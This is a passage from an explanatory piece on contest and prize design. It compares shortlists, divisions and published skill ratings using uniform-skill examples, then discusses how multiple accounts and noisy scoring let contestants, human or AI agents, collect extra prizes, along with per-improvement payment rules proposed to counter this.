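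Suppose the sponsor splits ten contestants, with skills distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, into two divisions of five. Each finalist faces the best of five contestants, so the rival's skill is below t with probability t⁵, and a finalist with skill v contributes (5/6)v⁶. The expected best entry is 0.521, compared with 0.450 in an open contest and 0.553 with a shortlist of two. With knock-out rounds, the sponsor gets about two thirds of the shortlist's gain over an open contest without using any information about skill.

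Divisions don't reduce the sponsor's work the way shortlisting does, because someone still has to judge all ten first-round entries. Those entries would also be poor, accounting for only 0.061 of the expected total of 0.818, because even a division winner has to win the final to be paid.

Moldovanu and Sela assume that each round requires fresh work, as in a programming tournament with a new problem in every round. In a logo contest, a designer could instead improve her first-round entry, so she would have more reason to work hard from the start.

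Under linear cost, separate divisions without a final are worse than an open contest for both objectives, because each division's winner gets only part of the prize money. With convex costs, they can increase the total. In an example with six contestants and quadratic costs, splitting them into two separate contests of three raises the total from 2.10 to 2.43. In another example, with four contestants, giving each semifinal winner a quarter of the prize money raises it from 2.23 to 2.66. Both baselines award a single prize, and Zhang's later result implies that a sponsor could do at least as well with one open contest by choosing the prize for each rank well.

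A more familiar format has a single qualifying round, from which the top few advance. Sun and colleagues argue that this format has no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule and more skilled people always do more work. Someone who changes her first-round effort also changes what she can infer about her rivals from being admitted. Their proof relies on the same doubtful beliefs as their shortlist result, so whether such an equilibrium exists probably remains an open question.

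### When it helps to publish contestants' skills

A platform could go further than a cut-off and show everyone's exact rating, as TopCoder did. With linear costs and a winner-take-all prize, this always lowers the expected total. Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest and second-highest skills. When skills are private, the expected total is the average of v₂. When skills are known, it is v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁), which is less than v₂ whenever v₁ and v₂ differ.

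Whether publishing contestants' skills improves the best entry depends on how many contestants there are. With two contestants whose skills are drawn from a uniform distribution, it lowers the expected best entry from 0.250 to 0.204, because the stronger one can hold back and the weaker one often gives up. With ten, it raises the expected best entry from 0.450 to 0.533. Eight of them see that they have no chance and stay out, so publishing everyone's skill works like a shortlist of two. In this uniform example, publishing skills raises the expected best entry when there are four or more contestants.

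The table compares the options for ten registrants.

| Rule | Expected total | Expected best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest, skills private | 0.818 | 0.450 |
| Two divisions and a final | 0.818 | 0.521 |
| Everyone's skill published | 0.781 | 0.533 |
| Two finalists, only the cut-off announced | 0.818 | 0.553 |

The cut-off works best because it removes weak contestants without telling the finalists which of them is ahead. A platform that uses a shortlist should therefore hide the finalists' ratings from each other. If it published them, the best entry would fall from 0.553 to 0.533 and the total from 0.818 to 0.781. Hiding ratings may be hard, since regular contestants on a small platform probably know who is best.

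This advice applies to sponsors who want people to work hard in a single contest. A platform with many contests may still want visible ratings because, as Archak suggested, they can help spread talent across contests.

### One person with several accounts

Shortlists depend on knowing who the registrants are. If one skilled person had two accounts with good records, she could take both places in a two-person final and win with a trivial entry. With five finalists, she would still face at least three others. But for ten registrants with uniform skills, expanding the final from two to five would lower the expected best entry from 0.553 to 0.471 if nobody cheated. Checking identities may cost less than this loss in quality, especially since only the finalists need checking.

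Second accounts also undermine rank prizes. Under TopCoder's two-to-one split, the best contestant could submit a slightly altered copy of her work from a second account and collect both prizes. If everyone did this, the contest would effectively become winner-take-all. If costs are linear, the sponsor might even get better work, but the second-best contestant would no longer receive a prize.

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) examines this problem in open frontier challenges, where people or AI agents take turns improving a shared solution. Whenever a submission beats the best score so far, the organizers publish it and everyone can build on it. Anyone can open as many accounts as they like.

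In their example, Carol raises the score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. With prizes of $600 and $400, Alice should win $600 and Carol $400. But if Alice submits her two steps from different accounts, she wins both prizes. A single prize of $1,000 prevents this, but then someone can copy Alice's solution, raise its score by 0.01, and take the whole prize.

Zanolini and Le consider a rule that pays for each improvement separately, at a rate fixed in advance. At $100 per point, Carol earns $400, Alice earns $1,000 whether she uses one account or two, and the copier earns $1. They prove that when scores are exact and payment depends only on the score before and after each step, only rules of this kind give people no reason to split or merge their steps.

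They also replayed the record of one track of QSB, a challenge to speed up a defense against quantum attacks, using its published prize schedule. The winner of one period could have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 with two accounts. The replay doesn't show that anyone did this.

These results don't carry over directly to all-pay auctions. Zanolini and Le compare payments for a fixed record of work and do not calculate how hard people would work under each payment rule. Paying for every improvement also removes the defining feature of an all-pay contest, since people who don't finish first still get paid. This rule would be hard to apply to logos, which have no agreed score and rarely build on one another.

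Zanolini and Le's analysis of noisy scores is more relevant to contests where entries take little effort. If judging involves luck, someone can keep submitting worthless work until it happens to score well. In 8 of 20 attempts on their own training runs, a noisy check accepted a change that only renamed a variable. They propose basing payments on fresh measurements and charging a fee for each submission that is at least as large as the average amount a worthless one would earn by luck.

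The organizers can set this fee only if they know how noisy the scores can be, and a contestant's own code can affect that noise. The total payout is also hard to limit. The rule paid out more than the pot in 35 to 42 percent of the simulated challenges.
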